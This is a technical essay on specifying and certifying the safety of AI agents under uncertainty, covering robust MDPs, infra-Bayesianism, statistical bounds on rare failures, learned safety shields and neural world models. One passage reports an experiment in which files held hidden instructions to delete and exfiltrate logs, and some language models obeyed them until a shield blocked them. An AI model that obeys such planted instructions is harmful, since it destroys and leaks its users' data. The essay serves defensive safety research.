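Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No single distribution justifies both choices, because preferring I means that red is more likely than blue, and preferring IV means that blue is more likely than red, since yellow counts equally in III and IV. Ranking the bets by their worst case gives both preferences. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses the same rule to price a bet. If the probability of red lies between q_min and q_max, a bet that pays 100 on red is worth 100 × q_min.

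Ellsberg's choices might be a mistake, so a case with a clear right answer is more persuasive. davidad, a former programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, offers one. A coin is biased, but nobody knows which way. You can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die showing 12 or more, which has a 45% chance. Whatever single probability you assign to heads, one side is at least 50% likely, so the die is never the best bet. But if an adversary can foresee your bet and bias the coin against it, the die is the best of the three.

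Bayesians have a good reply, which is to make the probabilities conditional on the bet. Someone who is sure that the coin will land tails after a bet on heads, and heads after a bet on tails, gives both bets no chance of winning and picks the die. davidad answers that this is a family of distributions, one for each action, and not a belief about how the coin will land. That is true, but an MDP also has a separate distribution for each action, so a safety engineer has little reason to object. More simply, the bettor can choose between heads and tails by privately tossing a fair coin. If the adversary can't foresee that toss, the bettor wins half the time, which beats the die.

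The Encyclopedia reports that Al-Najjar and Weinstein give a similar reply about Ellsberg's urn. They say that people treat the bets as if somebody could rig the odds, and that an ordinary probabilistic model of a rigged game can explain their choices. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. In an example like his, one bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second bet does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Someone with no idea of the coin's bias might refuse each bet because it could lose 10, and so miss the guaranteed gain. This counts against applying the worst case to each choice separately. A robust MDP applies it to whole policies, and the policy of taking both bets has a worst case of +5.

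The replies show that a Bayesian can model adversaries and need not be naive about ignorance, but they don't provide the prior probabilities. A prior over everything an adversary might do is hard to write down and harder to compute with. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, grant that priors over priors can represent ignorance, but find that they take a great deal of computation in high-dimensional or open-ended settings. The practical argument for using sets in a safety limit is that an engineer can often defend a bound on a probability but not a distribution within that bound.

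### Infra-Bayesianism

Robust MDPs take the set of models as given. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses how an agent could learn which set is right. Kosoy discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021), which presented it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for agents whose environment may not fit any hypothesis they can consider.

That situation is normal. A Bayesian learner's hypotheses are complete descriptions of the environment, and its usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. But the world is far more complex than any agent in it, and it may contain other agents of the same kind. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the example of two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may fall outside it. If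 both players use strategies outside the class, both of their assumptions are false.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, or law, maps each policy to a credal set of distributions over histories of actions and observations, so it can be incomplete. One law for the file agent might be that an archived copy survives at least 99.9% of the time, with no restriction on what the server's other users do. The law is true if the real distribution belongs to the set. A policy's value under a law is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. An agent that is unsure which law holds can put an ordinary prior on the laws and maximise the average of these worst-case values, so it assumes the worst only about what each law leaves open.

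Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study a version with T separate rounds. In each round the learner takes an action a, sees an observation o and earns a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A model M gives every action a set M(a) of distributions over observations. The guaranteed value of an action and the learner's regret are

f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)]

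regret = T × max over a of f(a) − E[total reward].

Regret thus compares the learner with somebody who knew M from the start but not what nature would choose within it.

Suppose archiving always earns 0.6 per task. Under model M₁, direct deletion earns between 0.9 and 1 on average, and under M₂ between 0.3 and 1. If only M₂ is true, the learner needs to average about 0.6 to have low regret. But if direct deletion always averages 0.95, both models are true, and low regret against M₁ requires an average of about 0.9. A learner with low regret against every true model therefore earns more when the environment is more favourable than the broadest model guarantees.

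The bounds require at least one model in the class to be true in every round, though nature may change its choice within the set and react to the learner's past behaviour. The class also has to be simple enough to learn. For two such classes, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. Their algorithms are not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a special case in which linear equations tie the average outcome to the action. They also prove that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for those almost certainly doesn't exist.

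A regret bound is also a weaker guarantee than a risk limit. If losing a database reduces reward by one unit, a regret bound of √T still allows about 1,000 lost databases in a million tasks.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The figure of a thousand losses depends on the agent getting a fresh database every time. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, M(a) is the same after every history, so a bad choice affects only that round and the next round has the same possibilities. Their framework also covers agents that act over many steps, but only if each episode starts anew.

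Without a reset, regret bounds of this kind can be impossible. Suppose the file agent finds an undocumented command called "purge" and earns 0.5 per task until it uses the command. In world A, purging clears out junk for good and raises the reward to 1 per task. In world B, it destroys the database and the reward is 0 from then on. An agent that purges after t of its T tasks loses 0.5t in world A, by waiting, and 0.5(T − t) in world B, by purging. The losses add up to 0.5T whatever t is, so the regret in one of the worlds is at least T/4, which grows in proportion to T. Better exploration can't help, because the agent can't tell the worlds apart until it purges, and in world B the damage is then permanent.

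The agent can break the deadlock if it can hand the decision to an adviser, such as an administrator who knows the server. It can then learn which world it is in by watching whether the administrator purges. This works only if the administrator avoids the trap and also purges when it is safe, because the agent learns nothing about the command from an administrator who never purges. Advice also takes up people's time, so a useful agent has to need it less and less often.

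A pessimistic agent does not need an adviser. It keeps every model that fits its data and chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. Worlds A and B both fit, so it never purges. This keeps it safe in B, but in A it forgoes half the possible reward for ever, so the regret bound no longer holds. Pessimism works well with an adviser, though. The agent acts alone where the worst case is acceptable and otherwise defers to the adviser, whose choices gradually rule out models.

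However, pessimism protects only against dangers that appear in some model in the set. If the administrator purges safely on ten servers, the agent may conclude that the command is safe everywhere. It will be careful on the eleventh only if the set still contains a model in which the command is unsafe there.

### How wide should the set be?

Whether an agent passes depends on which models are in the set, and the mixed definition doesn't specify which to include. With a limit of 1% per task, an agent that always deletes directly passes if the interval for the loss rate per call ends at 10⁻⁴ and fails if it ends at 2 × 10⁻⁴.

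Critics can object to any choice of how wide the set of models should be. A narrow set gives nearly the same answers as a single probability, so it adds little. A set wide enough to cover real ignorance includes, for every action, a model in which that action is disastrous. This holds even for "archive first" and "halt", so the paralysis objection to possibilistic definitions applies here too. If the width is somewhere in between, whoever chooses it can determine the verdict.

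One response is that exact probabilities are no less arbitrary. Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that hardly anyone thinks a belief like "the chance of rain is 0.50496847" is reasonable, and that once people accept some imprecision, they can only disagree about how much. This is a fair point, but an engineer who has to certify an agent must still decide how wide the range of probabilities should be.

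Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, makes the more useful suggestion of replacing the single set with a series of nested ones. The smaller sets support more precise claims, in which the decision-maker has less confidence. Decisions with higher stakes should use larger sets. Hill compares the series to a scientific community, with the leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. A claim that only the leading scientists agree on may be enough for a minor decision. The file agent could similarly use a narrow interval when it deletes temporary files and a wide one when it accesses the database. Somebody still has to decide which set to use for which stakes, but they can do so before they know which agents will pass.

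Data can also set the width of the intervals. Brorholt and colleagues compute intervals that contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence level and become narrower as observations accumulate. Starting with every possible prior and updating each by Bayes' rule would not narrow the range. Suppose some evidence is a thousand times likelier if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A prior of 0.001 rises to about 0.5, but a prior of 10⁻⁹ rises only to about 10⁻⁶, and there are always smaller priors, so the posteriors still run from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this problem belief inertia and mentions discarding the members of the set that made the evidence very improbable as a possible remedy. Confidence intervals do something similar when they leave out probabilities that fit the data badly.

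Infra-Bayesianism offers the most ambitious answer, because it makes the width part of what the agent learns. The class can contain both narrow and wide laws, and a learner with low regret does about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees. A designer can include a law that allows everything, which is certain to be true but guarantees next to nothing. However, the learner finds out which narrow laws are false by acting and doing worse than they guarantee. That is acceptable when the worst result is a slow archive disk, but when a command might destroy the only copy of the database, somebody has to choose the width before the agent acts.

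An engineer can at least make that choice visible by reporting the widest set under which the agent passes. An agent that always deletes directly meets the 1% limit if the loss rate is no more than about 1.005 × 10⁻⁴ per call, about ten times the estimate of 10⁻⁵. People can then use records of past deletions to help judge whether a tenfold error is plausible. An agent that always archives passes if the chance that a full disk destroys the data is below the same figure. But if no disk has ever filled up, what people can infer from the records about the probability of that event depends on how many calls the records cover and on whether anyone thought to include the event in the model.

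## What data can say about transitions never observed

Suppose the file agent has called "archive first" 300,000 times without losing the database. This record can support an upper bound on the probability of a loss, but it can't show that a loss is impossible, however long it grows. Methods that learn shields from data get around this by making assumptions in advance about which transitions can occur.

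### The rule of three

Let p be the true probability of a loss on one call. Assume that p is the same for every call and that no call affects another. The probability of n calls without a loss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the engineer can rule out every value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

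The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and it is common in medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact formula for trials with few patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one, the risk could still be 3%.

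For the file agent, 300,000 calls without a loss give an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ per call. A limit of 1% per task requires only 299 tasks without a loss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The possibilistic definition requires p = 0, which no finite n can establish. If p were 10⁻⁹, the agent would complete 300,000 calls without a loss 99.97% of the time, so the record hardly distinguishes that value from zero. With more calls, the same problem remains for smaller values of p.

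A single observed loss proves that the transition to *lost* exists, so the agent permanently fails the possibilistic definition. It may still pass the probabilistic one, because one loss in 300,000 calls raises the 95% bound only to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per call, or 0.16% per task.

### Confidence is not the chance of a loss

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If p were exactly 10⁻⁵ and many engineers each collected 300,000 calls, about one in twenty would see no losses. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra calls than lowering the bound. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 2.3 times as many calls, while lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

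Some engineers may want to combine the confidence level and the risk bound into one probability by treating 95% confidence as a 95% degree of belief. If the bound is 0.1% per task, the overall chance of a loss on a task could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%, because nothing limits the risk if the bound is wrong. To get this figure below 1% with the same bound, they would need more than 99% confidence. A specification therefore has to state both numbers and whether its risk limit applies to the bound or to the combined probability.

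### Where a belief in zero comes from

Bayesian methods give a probability distribution for p, but they need a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers events that are conceivable but absent from the data, and warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice. If the engineer starts with every value of p equally likely, the expected loss rate after 300,000 clean calls is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, halves this. Over a million tasks of 100 calls, the expected number of lost databases is about 330 with the first prior and 170 with the second. Using the rule of three's upper limit as if it were an estimate would give 1,000. The paper cautions against using 95% bounds this way in later calculations and recommends putting all available information into the prior.

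Both priors give zero probability to p being exactly zero, so no amount of data can convince the engineer that a loss is impossible. An engineer could instead start out 50% sure that a loss is impossible. How much the clean record then raises that probability depends on how the other 50% is spread over the nonzero values of p.

- If it is spread evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, most of those values make a clean record extremely unlikely, and the belief that a loss is impossible rises to 99.9997%.
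- If it all lies on p = 10⁻⁹, a clean record is almost as likely as under p = 0, and the belief rises only to 50.01%.

The near-certainty in the first case comes mostly from having given very small positive values of p almost no weight.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, use "probability of perfection" for the belief that a system has no faults. They argue that avoiding bugs, removing them and proving their absence provides evidence for perfection, and only indirectly for any particular failure rate. Such evidence gives the engineer a better reason to believe that the failure rate is zero than a log with no failures does. But they also complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

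### Assuming the graph, a minimum probability or a list

Observing 299 clean tasks certifies only the policy that performed them. A shield has to work for policies that nobody has observed, so its builders estimate the effects of each action in each state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute an interval for the probability of every possible transition and use the intervals to define a robust MDP. If a next state never appears in the samples, its interval runs from zero to a small positive number.

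All the intervals must hold simultaneously, so the method divides the permitted error among them. With 1,000 states and 5 actions there are up to 5 million transitions (1,000 × 1,000 × 5), so an overall error of 5% leaves 10⁻⁸ for each. This raises the bound for an unobserved transition only from 3/n, the rule of three, to 18.4/n.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that these intervals cannot prove that a transition is absent, however many samples there are. Their proof of safety requires only that the set of models contain the true one, so a bound such as "between 0 and 10⁻⁵" is enough in principle. Over a task of 100 calls, it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. In the worst model, however, each call destroys the database with probability 10⁻⁵, so if the specification has no time limit and the agent keeps archiving forever, the database is certain to be lost eventually.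 The shield can then approve endless archiving only if somebody establishes that the transition does not exist, so its probabilistic guarantee depends on a possibilistic fact.

In their experiments, the researchers assume either that the graph is known or that every possible transition has at least a minimum probability, p_min. Under the second assumption, if the lower bounds on the probabilities of the next states already seen add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min is left for any other transition. The shield can then rule out further transitions at the chosen confidence level.

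The simplest case is an action that has always led to the same next state. The table gives the number of samples needed to rule out one other transition, using the calculation behind the rule of three.

| Assumed p_min | Samples at 95% confidence | Samples if 5 million transitions share the 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 300 | about 1,800 |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 | about 1.8 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 18 million |

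Actions with several results need more samples. If an action leads to each of two states half the time, the sum of the two lower bounds falls short of 1 by about 1.96/√n, with 95% confidence for each interval. Getting that gap below 0.01 takes about 38,000 samples, compared with 300 for an action with one result.

The engineer has to assume a value for p_min because the data cannot supply one, and a wrong value can cause harm unnoticed. Suppose the engineer assumes 0.01, but a full disk destroys the database on one archive call in a thousand. There is a 74% chance that 300 sampled calls include no loss, so the shield will probably treat archiving as harmless. An agent that archives 100 times per task would then lose the database in 9.5% of tasks.

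The right p_min also depends on how the engineer defines the state. Direct deletion might destroy the database only while a background job runs between two and three in the morning, with a probability of 10⁻⁵ averaged over the day. If the state includes the hour, the probability is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ in that hour and zero otherwise, so p_min can be 24 times larger. The engineer then needs only about 12,500 samples from that hour. But if calls are spread evenly over the day, the engineer has to log 300,000 calls to get them.

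Brorholt and colleagues assume that the graph is known but the probabilities are not. They describe this as much more realistic than assuming exact probabilities, and for a robot on a grid it usually is, because the designer can list the squares that one move can reach. But the server's graph wrongly omits the arrow from "archive first" to *lost*, so their method would never estimate the probability of that transition.

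Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, ask for a list of possible next states for each kind of tool call in each state. As with a classical shield's model, the guarantee still holds if the list includes impossible states, but not if it omits a possible one. When the list contains only one state, the method assigns it probability one without using any data. If the engineer lists *intact* as the only possible next state after "archive first", the certificate includes no risk from archiving.

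The list is a weaker assumption than a known graph because it can include transitions that are not actually possible. A cautious engineer could put *lost* on every list, but the agent would then need a great deal of data before the shield allowed any action.

### How learned shields perform

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields that treat observed frequencies as the true probabilities. They tested two variants of each of three simulated environments: a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. For every state and action they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples, with an overall confidence level of 95%.

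The robust shields met the safety limit wherever the researchers could build them. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, as in the version of Pac-Man where moves can slip. The shields based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. As the number of samples grew, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield that used the exact probabilities.

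The safety measurements use only 15 evaluation episodes for each of three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would only bound the risk at about 6.4%, which is above the 5% limit in the ordinary Pac-Man task, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the measured rates. Where moves can slip in these environments, they do so 10% of the time, so 20,000 samples include about 2,000 slips. The experiments therefore show the effects of poor estimates of common transitions, but they do not test transitions too rare to appear in the samples.

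Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could sample every action in a simulator. Brorholt and colleagues used adaptive shields that learn from the agent's experience, so the shield influences which data it gets. They tested 21 configurations in five environments and repeated each run 100 times. The default shield was robust, with a 100-step lookahead and a 5% risk threshold, and changed after every 1,000 episodes.

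In most environments the default shield led to about as many violations as one with the exact probabilities, but it could cost a lot of reward. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it:

| Shield | Reward | Final policy's risk per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

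The learned shield cut the reward by more than half at about the same risk. A robust shield blocks barely tested actions as well as dangerous ones, so the agent may never gather the data that would show which are safe.

To avoid this problem, the agent explored on 5% of its steps by picking at random from all actions, including those the shield would have blocked. When the researchers confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the environments. Unshielded exploration is acceptable in a simulation, but on a live server the agent would sometimes delete files next to the only copy of the database.

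Robust shields did not always lead to safer policies either. In an aircraft task, the default shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, despite the 5% threshold. The agent had found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals there. Other routes, possibly safer ones, still had wide intervals, so the shield kept the agent on the first route. In this task, the shield also mostly used its fallback for states where no action meets the threshold. The default method for computing intervals has no guarantee for finite data, and the alternative that has one sometimes produced intervals too wide to be useful.

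### A hazard that was absent from the logs

Baheri and Wei tested their approach on an agent similar to the file agent. Their sandbox records whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has confirmation for a change, and has issued a destructive call. The agent must make an authorised change within ten calls. It can do harm by obtaining write permission before confirmation and then writing or deleting in the protected directory, or by deleting elsewhere and then sending data out.

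The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never took either route. Baheri and Wei built five shields from the same kind of logs, with a risk limit of 5%. They then ran an adversarial agent that did as much harm as each shield allowed, and averaged the results over 200 random seeds.

| Shield | Adversary's risk | State–action pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 100% | 0% |
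| Certificate for the logging agent only | 100% | 0% |
| Block anything seen fewer than 10 times | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust | 0% | 4.2% |

The shield based on observed frequencies gave the unseen harm a probability of zero, certified the agent as having no risk, and failed every time. If the logs contained too few examples of an action in some state, the robust shield instead assumed the worst result on the list and blocked the action if that result could lead to too much risk. A competent agent still succeeded in 99% of episodes under all five shields.

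The same robust shield, without refitting, then supervised seven controllers: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each model at two settings of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. By the rule of three, this bounds each controller's risk at 2% and their average risk at 0.29%.

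The shield affected the models differently. At the less random setting, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes without the shield. The shield blocked its forbidden deletions and left its success rate at 55.3%. A mid-sized model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked the change, the model asked for confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%.

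These results support the method for dangerous actions that the logs do not contain. A full archive disk is a different problem, because the loss is a rare result of an action that the logs contain many times. If *lost* is listed as a possible result of "archive first", the guarantee holds, but the bound is very loose. The method limits the total difference between the observed and true distributions, and this limit shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. For a single action with two listed results, 300,000 clean calls leave a possible loss rate of about 0.25% per call, some 250 times the rule of three's figure. Over 100 calls the risk could be 22%, so the shield would block repeated archiving even though the data are enough to certify it under a 1% limit. The method would need about 180 million clean calls to certify it, compared with about 30,000 for the rule of three.

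Both calculations also assume that the recorded facts include everything relevant about the past. This assumption fails if a disk can fill up and its free space isn't recorded. Hundreds of thousands of clean calls on half-empty disks are then poor evidence about the call that uses the last free space. Baheri and Wei check the assumption by testing whether what happens next also depends on the previous state. When they deleted the record of confirmation from the sandbox, the test found this dependence in four of the seven state–action pairs it could examine. With the full record, it found none in 15. They stress that the test can show that the recorded facts are insufficient, but never that they are sufficient. For example, it can't detect the disk problem if no disk filled up in the logs.

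### Very low failure rates

Testing takes impractically long when the acceptable risk is tiny. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. If the system just meets this requirement, the expected wait for one failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected wait is still about 114 years.

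Engineers have tried two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied a model of this kind to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% of inputs over six successive bugs. The model predicted that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program met the target, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

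Testing for independence runs into the original difficulty again. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. An engineer could test for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure, yet assuming independence would understate the risk of joint failure by a factor of several hundred.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts out ignorant in a particular sense, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ without failing. Showing a median time to failure of a million hours would therefore take a million hours of failure-free testing. To accept that figure after only a thousand hours, an observer would have to believe it almost from the start.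 According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 7 of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate with statistical testing.

However, the limit depends on the system. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. They had meant that each kind of evidence can support claims only up to some limit, which changes with technology. For example, faster and cheaper computers now make very long tests on emulators feasible.

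Testing many copies in parallel could help with the file agent. A 99% chance of completing a million tasks without a loss requires a loss rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per call, and demonstrating that rate takes about 30 billion calls without a loss. At one second per call, that is 950 years for one agent but only 35 days for 10,000 copies. It is harder to know whether the emulated servers fill their disks as often as real ones do and whether the test would detect a truncated archive, and long testing can't replace that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such doubts about the test equipment, and about whatever judges the results, matter more as the statistical limits become less restrictive.

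### Estimating everything unseen at once

Calculations that bound one named event at a time don't account for the combined risk of many rare events. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Each such fault is negligible on its own, but a system with thousands of them would fail often.

The missing mass is the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared. The Good-Turing estimate of it, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of outcomes that appear exactly once in the log divided by the number of calls. It does not require a list of possible outcomes.

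This works because any call in a log of n can be treated as a fresh draw from the same source as the other n − 1. Its outcome is new relative to those n − 1 calls exactly when it appears only once in the full log. Averaged over all n choices, the expected share of calls whose outcome appears only once therefore equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 calls.

Suppose the engineer classifies the server's response to each of 10,000 archive calls and finds 20 responses that occurred only once. The estimated missing mass is 0.2% per call, so a task of 100 calls has about an 18% chance of producing a response not in the log. If the engineer treats every unlogged response as a possible loss, the agent fails a 1% limit.

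If no response appears exactly once in the log, the estimated missing mass is zero, but the true missing mass may not be. An outcome with probability 1/n is absent from a log of n calls about 37% of the time. A safer method is to split the log in two, use the first part to define which outcomes count as familiar, and check the second part for unfamiliar ones. If the second part contains 300,000 calls and no unfamiliar outcomes, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the missing mass of 10⁻⁵ per call, with 95% confidence.

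This bound can replace the known graph, p_min and the list of successors for limiting risk over a fixed number of calls. The engineer does not have to anticipate a full disk, provided that its effects would look different from a normal result. But because the bound is above zero, it can't show that an agent meets a possibilistic definition or support a guarantee for an agent that archives forever. It also applies only to the state and action that produced the log. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, a separate bound of 10⁻⁵ for each pair would take 1.5 billion test calls, even before allowing for the chance that some of the bounds are wrong.

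The estimate also depends on how people sort outcomes. If the log records only "finished" or "error", a truncated copy that reports no error counts as "finished", which has been seen before, so the missing mass excludes it. If the log records the exact time and every byte of the response, no two outcomes are the same and the estimated missing mass is 100%. The same happens with raw camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. A person or a learned model therefore has to determine which differences matter before anyone can estimate the missing mass usefully.

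## Safety judgements made inside neural world models

In a neural world model, a trained network sorts raw observations, such as camera images, into states. A safety judgement depends on which differences between observations the network learned to keep, and on what it predicts for situations that were rare or absent in its training data.

### How a network predicts a future

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) divides a neural world model into three learned parts. An encoder turns an observation into a latent state, a list of numbers representing the current situation. A dynamics network takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. A decoder turns latent states back into images, which lets people inspect them. For safety work, engineers often add a cost head, an extra output that estimates whether a latent state is unsafe.

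To look further ahead, the dynamics network takes its own prediction as its next input:

z₀ → ẑ₁ → ẑ₂ → … → ẑ_H,

with one action at each arrow. Researchers call this an imagined trajectory. The file agent could generate hundreds of them for "archive first" without touching the server. But each part can fail outside its training data, and the later parts amplify early errors. If the encoder drops the free space on the archive disk, for example, the dynamics network can't predict that the disk will fill up.

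*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents two versions of one shield. In the first, the set of states is finite, and the guarantee holds once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The second works from images, using a world model called DreamerV3. Its guarantee requires the learned dynamics to be accurate enough, which visit counts cannot establish because the latent states have so many possible values that most occur at most once.

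### What "possible" means for a network

Many dynamics networks predict a bell curve for each number in the next latent state. A bell curve is above zero everywhere, so under the model any latent state, including an unsafe one, can follow any other. The possibilistic definition, taken literally, then rules out every action, even "halt". Networks that assign a probability to each outcome in a list usually have the same problem, because softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero. These positive probabilities come from the mathematical form of the output, so they are not evidence that an unsafe outcome can happen.

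Other networks predict a single next state, which rules out all others. Even a model that predicts bell curves can, in practice, leave out an event. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the car drove into that region in an imagined trajectory, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place on the next step.

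Getting rid of such hallucinations would not be enough to fix this. *MEND* (2026) calls an imagined trajectory free of hallucination if its state at each step lies in a set of valid states for that step. This is close to a possibilistic standard, but it only requires that whatever the model predicts could really happen. Safety requires a sound over-approximation, which has to include everything that could really happen. A model that always predicts a successful archive meets the first requirement but not the second.

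An engineer could also treat next states below a chosen probability as impossible. The verdict then depends on that cut-off, so the definition is no longer possibilistic. Most practical methods do something similar but differ in the rule for what to ignore.

### Shields that sample imagined futures

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes a shield that generates a fixed number of imagined trajectories under the agent's policy and intervenes if the share containing a violation exceeds a threshold. Sampling from the policy focuses computation on what the agent is likely to do. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that earlier latent shields had a 15-step look-ahead, and extends it with safety critics, which are networks that estimate the cost beyond the last imagined step. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*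 (2023), a separately trained safe policy takes over unless the estimated chance of staying safe exceeds the required level by a margin.

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield simulates what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and a backup policy then took control. It allows the action if the risk is below a budget for that step, and the budgets for all steps add up to at most the risk limit. If the limit is 1% over 100 steps, an equal split gives each step a budget of 10⁻⁴. By the rule of three, the shield would need about 30,000 simulated futures without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below that budget, and it would have to repeat this at every step.

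Sampling guarantees only that the estimate is close to the violation probability in the model. Applying the estimate to the server requires assuming that the model's dynamics are close to the server's over the whole look-ahead. More samples don't support this assumption, because they come from the same model.

### Ensembles that treat disagreement as doubt

Researchers often train several networks on the same data from different random starting points to find out where a model is unreliable. The networks should agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. Seo and colleagues measure this disagreement as the entropy (spread) of the networks' pooled prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The result is zero if every network predicts a 50% chance of loss, because they agree, and large if half predict a certain loss and half a certain success.

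They build this measure into a latent safety filter, which scores each latent state by

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(ẑ′) }.

Here l(z) is a learned margin that is negative in unsafe states, and ẑ′ is the predicted next state. V(z) is the smallest margin the agent will encounter if it acts as safely as it can, so a negative value means the agent can no longer avoid an unsafe state. The formula resembles the backward computation for a ban on unsafe states, but it uses one predicted next state instead of all possible ones. Reinforcement learning also only approximates V. Seo and colleagues add a rule that any transition with too much disagreement counts as unsafe.

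In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states, even though the training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures. A variant that checked only whether the predicted latent state resembled the training data recognised 56%, because the dynamics network tends to predict states that resemble the training data even when its inputs do not.

The method does not guarantee that networks disagree where they are wrong, and they can agree on an error in at least two ways. One is when the world changes but the inputs still look normal. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned the old speed from the same data, so they disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car crashed.

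The other involves long predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) finds that disagreement reflects uncertainty about a single step but not the error that accumulates over many. In the type of model studied there, imagined trajectories drift towards regions with plenty of data. The networks' predictions agree in those regions, even as they move further from what would really happen. The car that jumped to safety may be an example.

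### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from data. Suppose an engineer computes an error score for each of 99 calibration runs that the model did not train on, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If a new run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that all orderings of the 100 runs are equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it stays within the threshold with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

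The guarantee depends on the score. Seo and colleagues use the disagreement in runs that resemble the training data, so the guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by treating a familiar run as unfamiliar. It does not limit how many dangerous situations the filter will miss. When they raised the threshold by 0.3 above the calibrated value in the car test, the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised fell from 95% to 43%.

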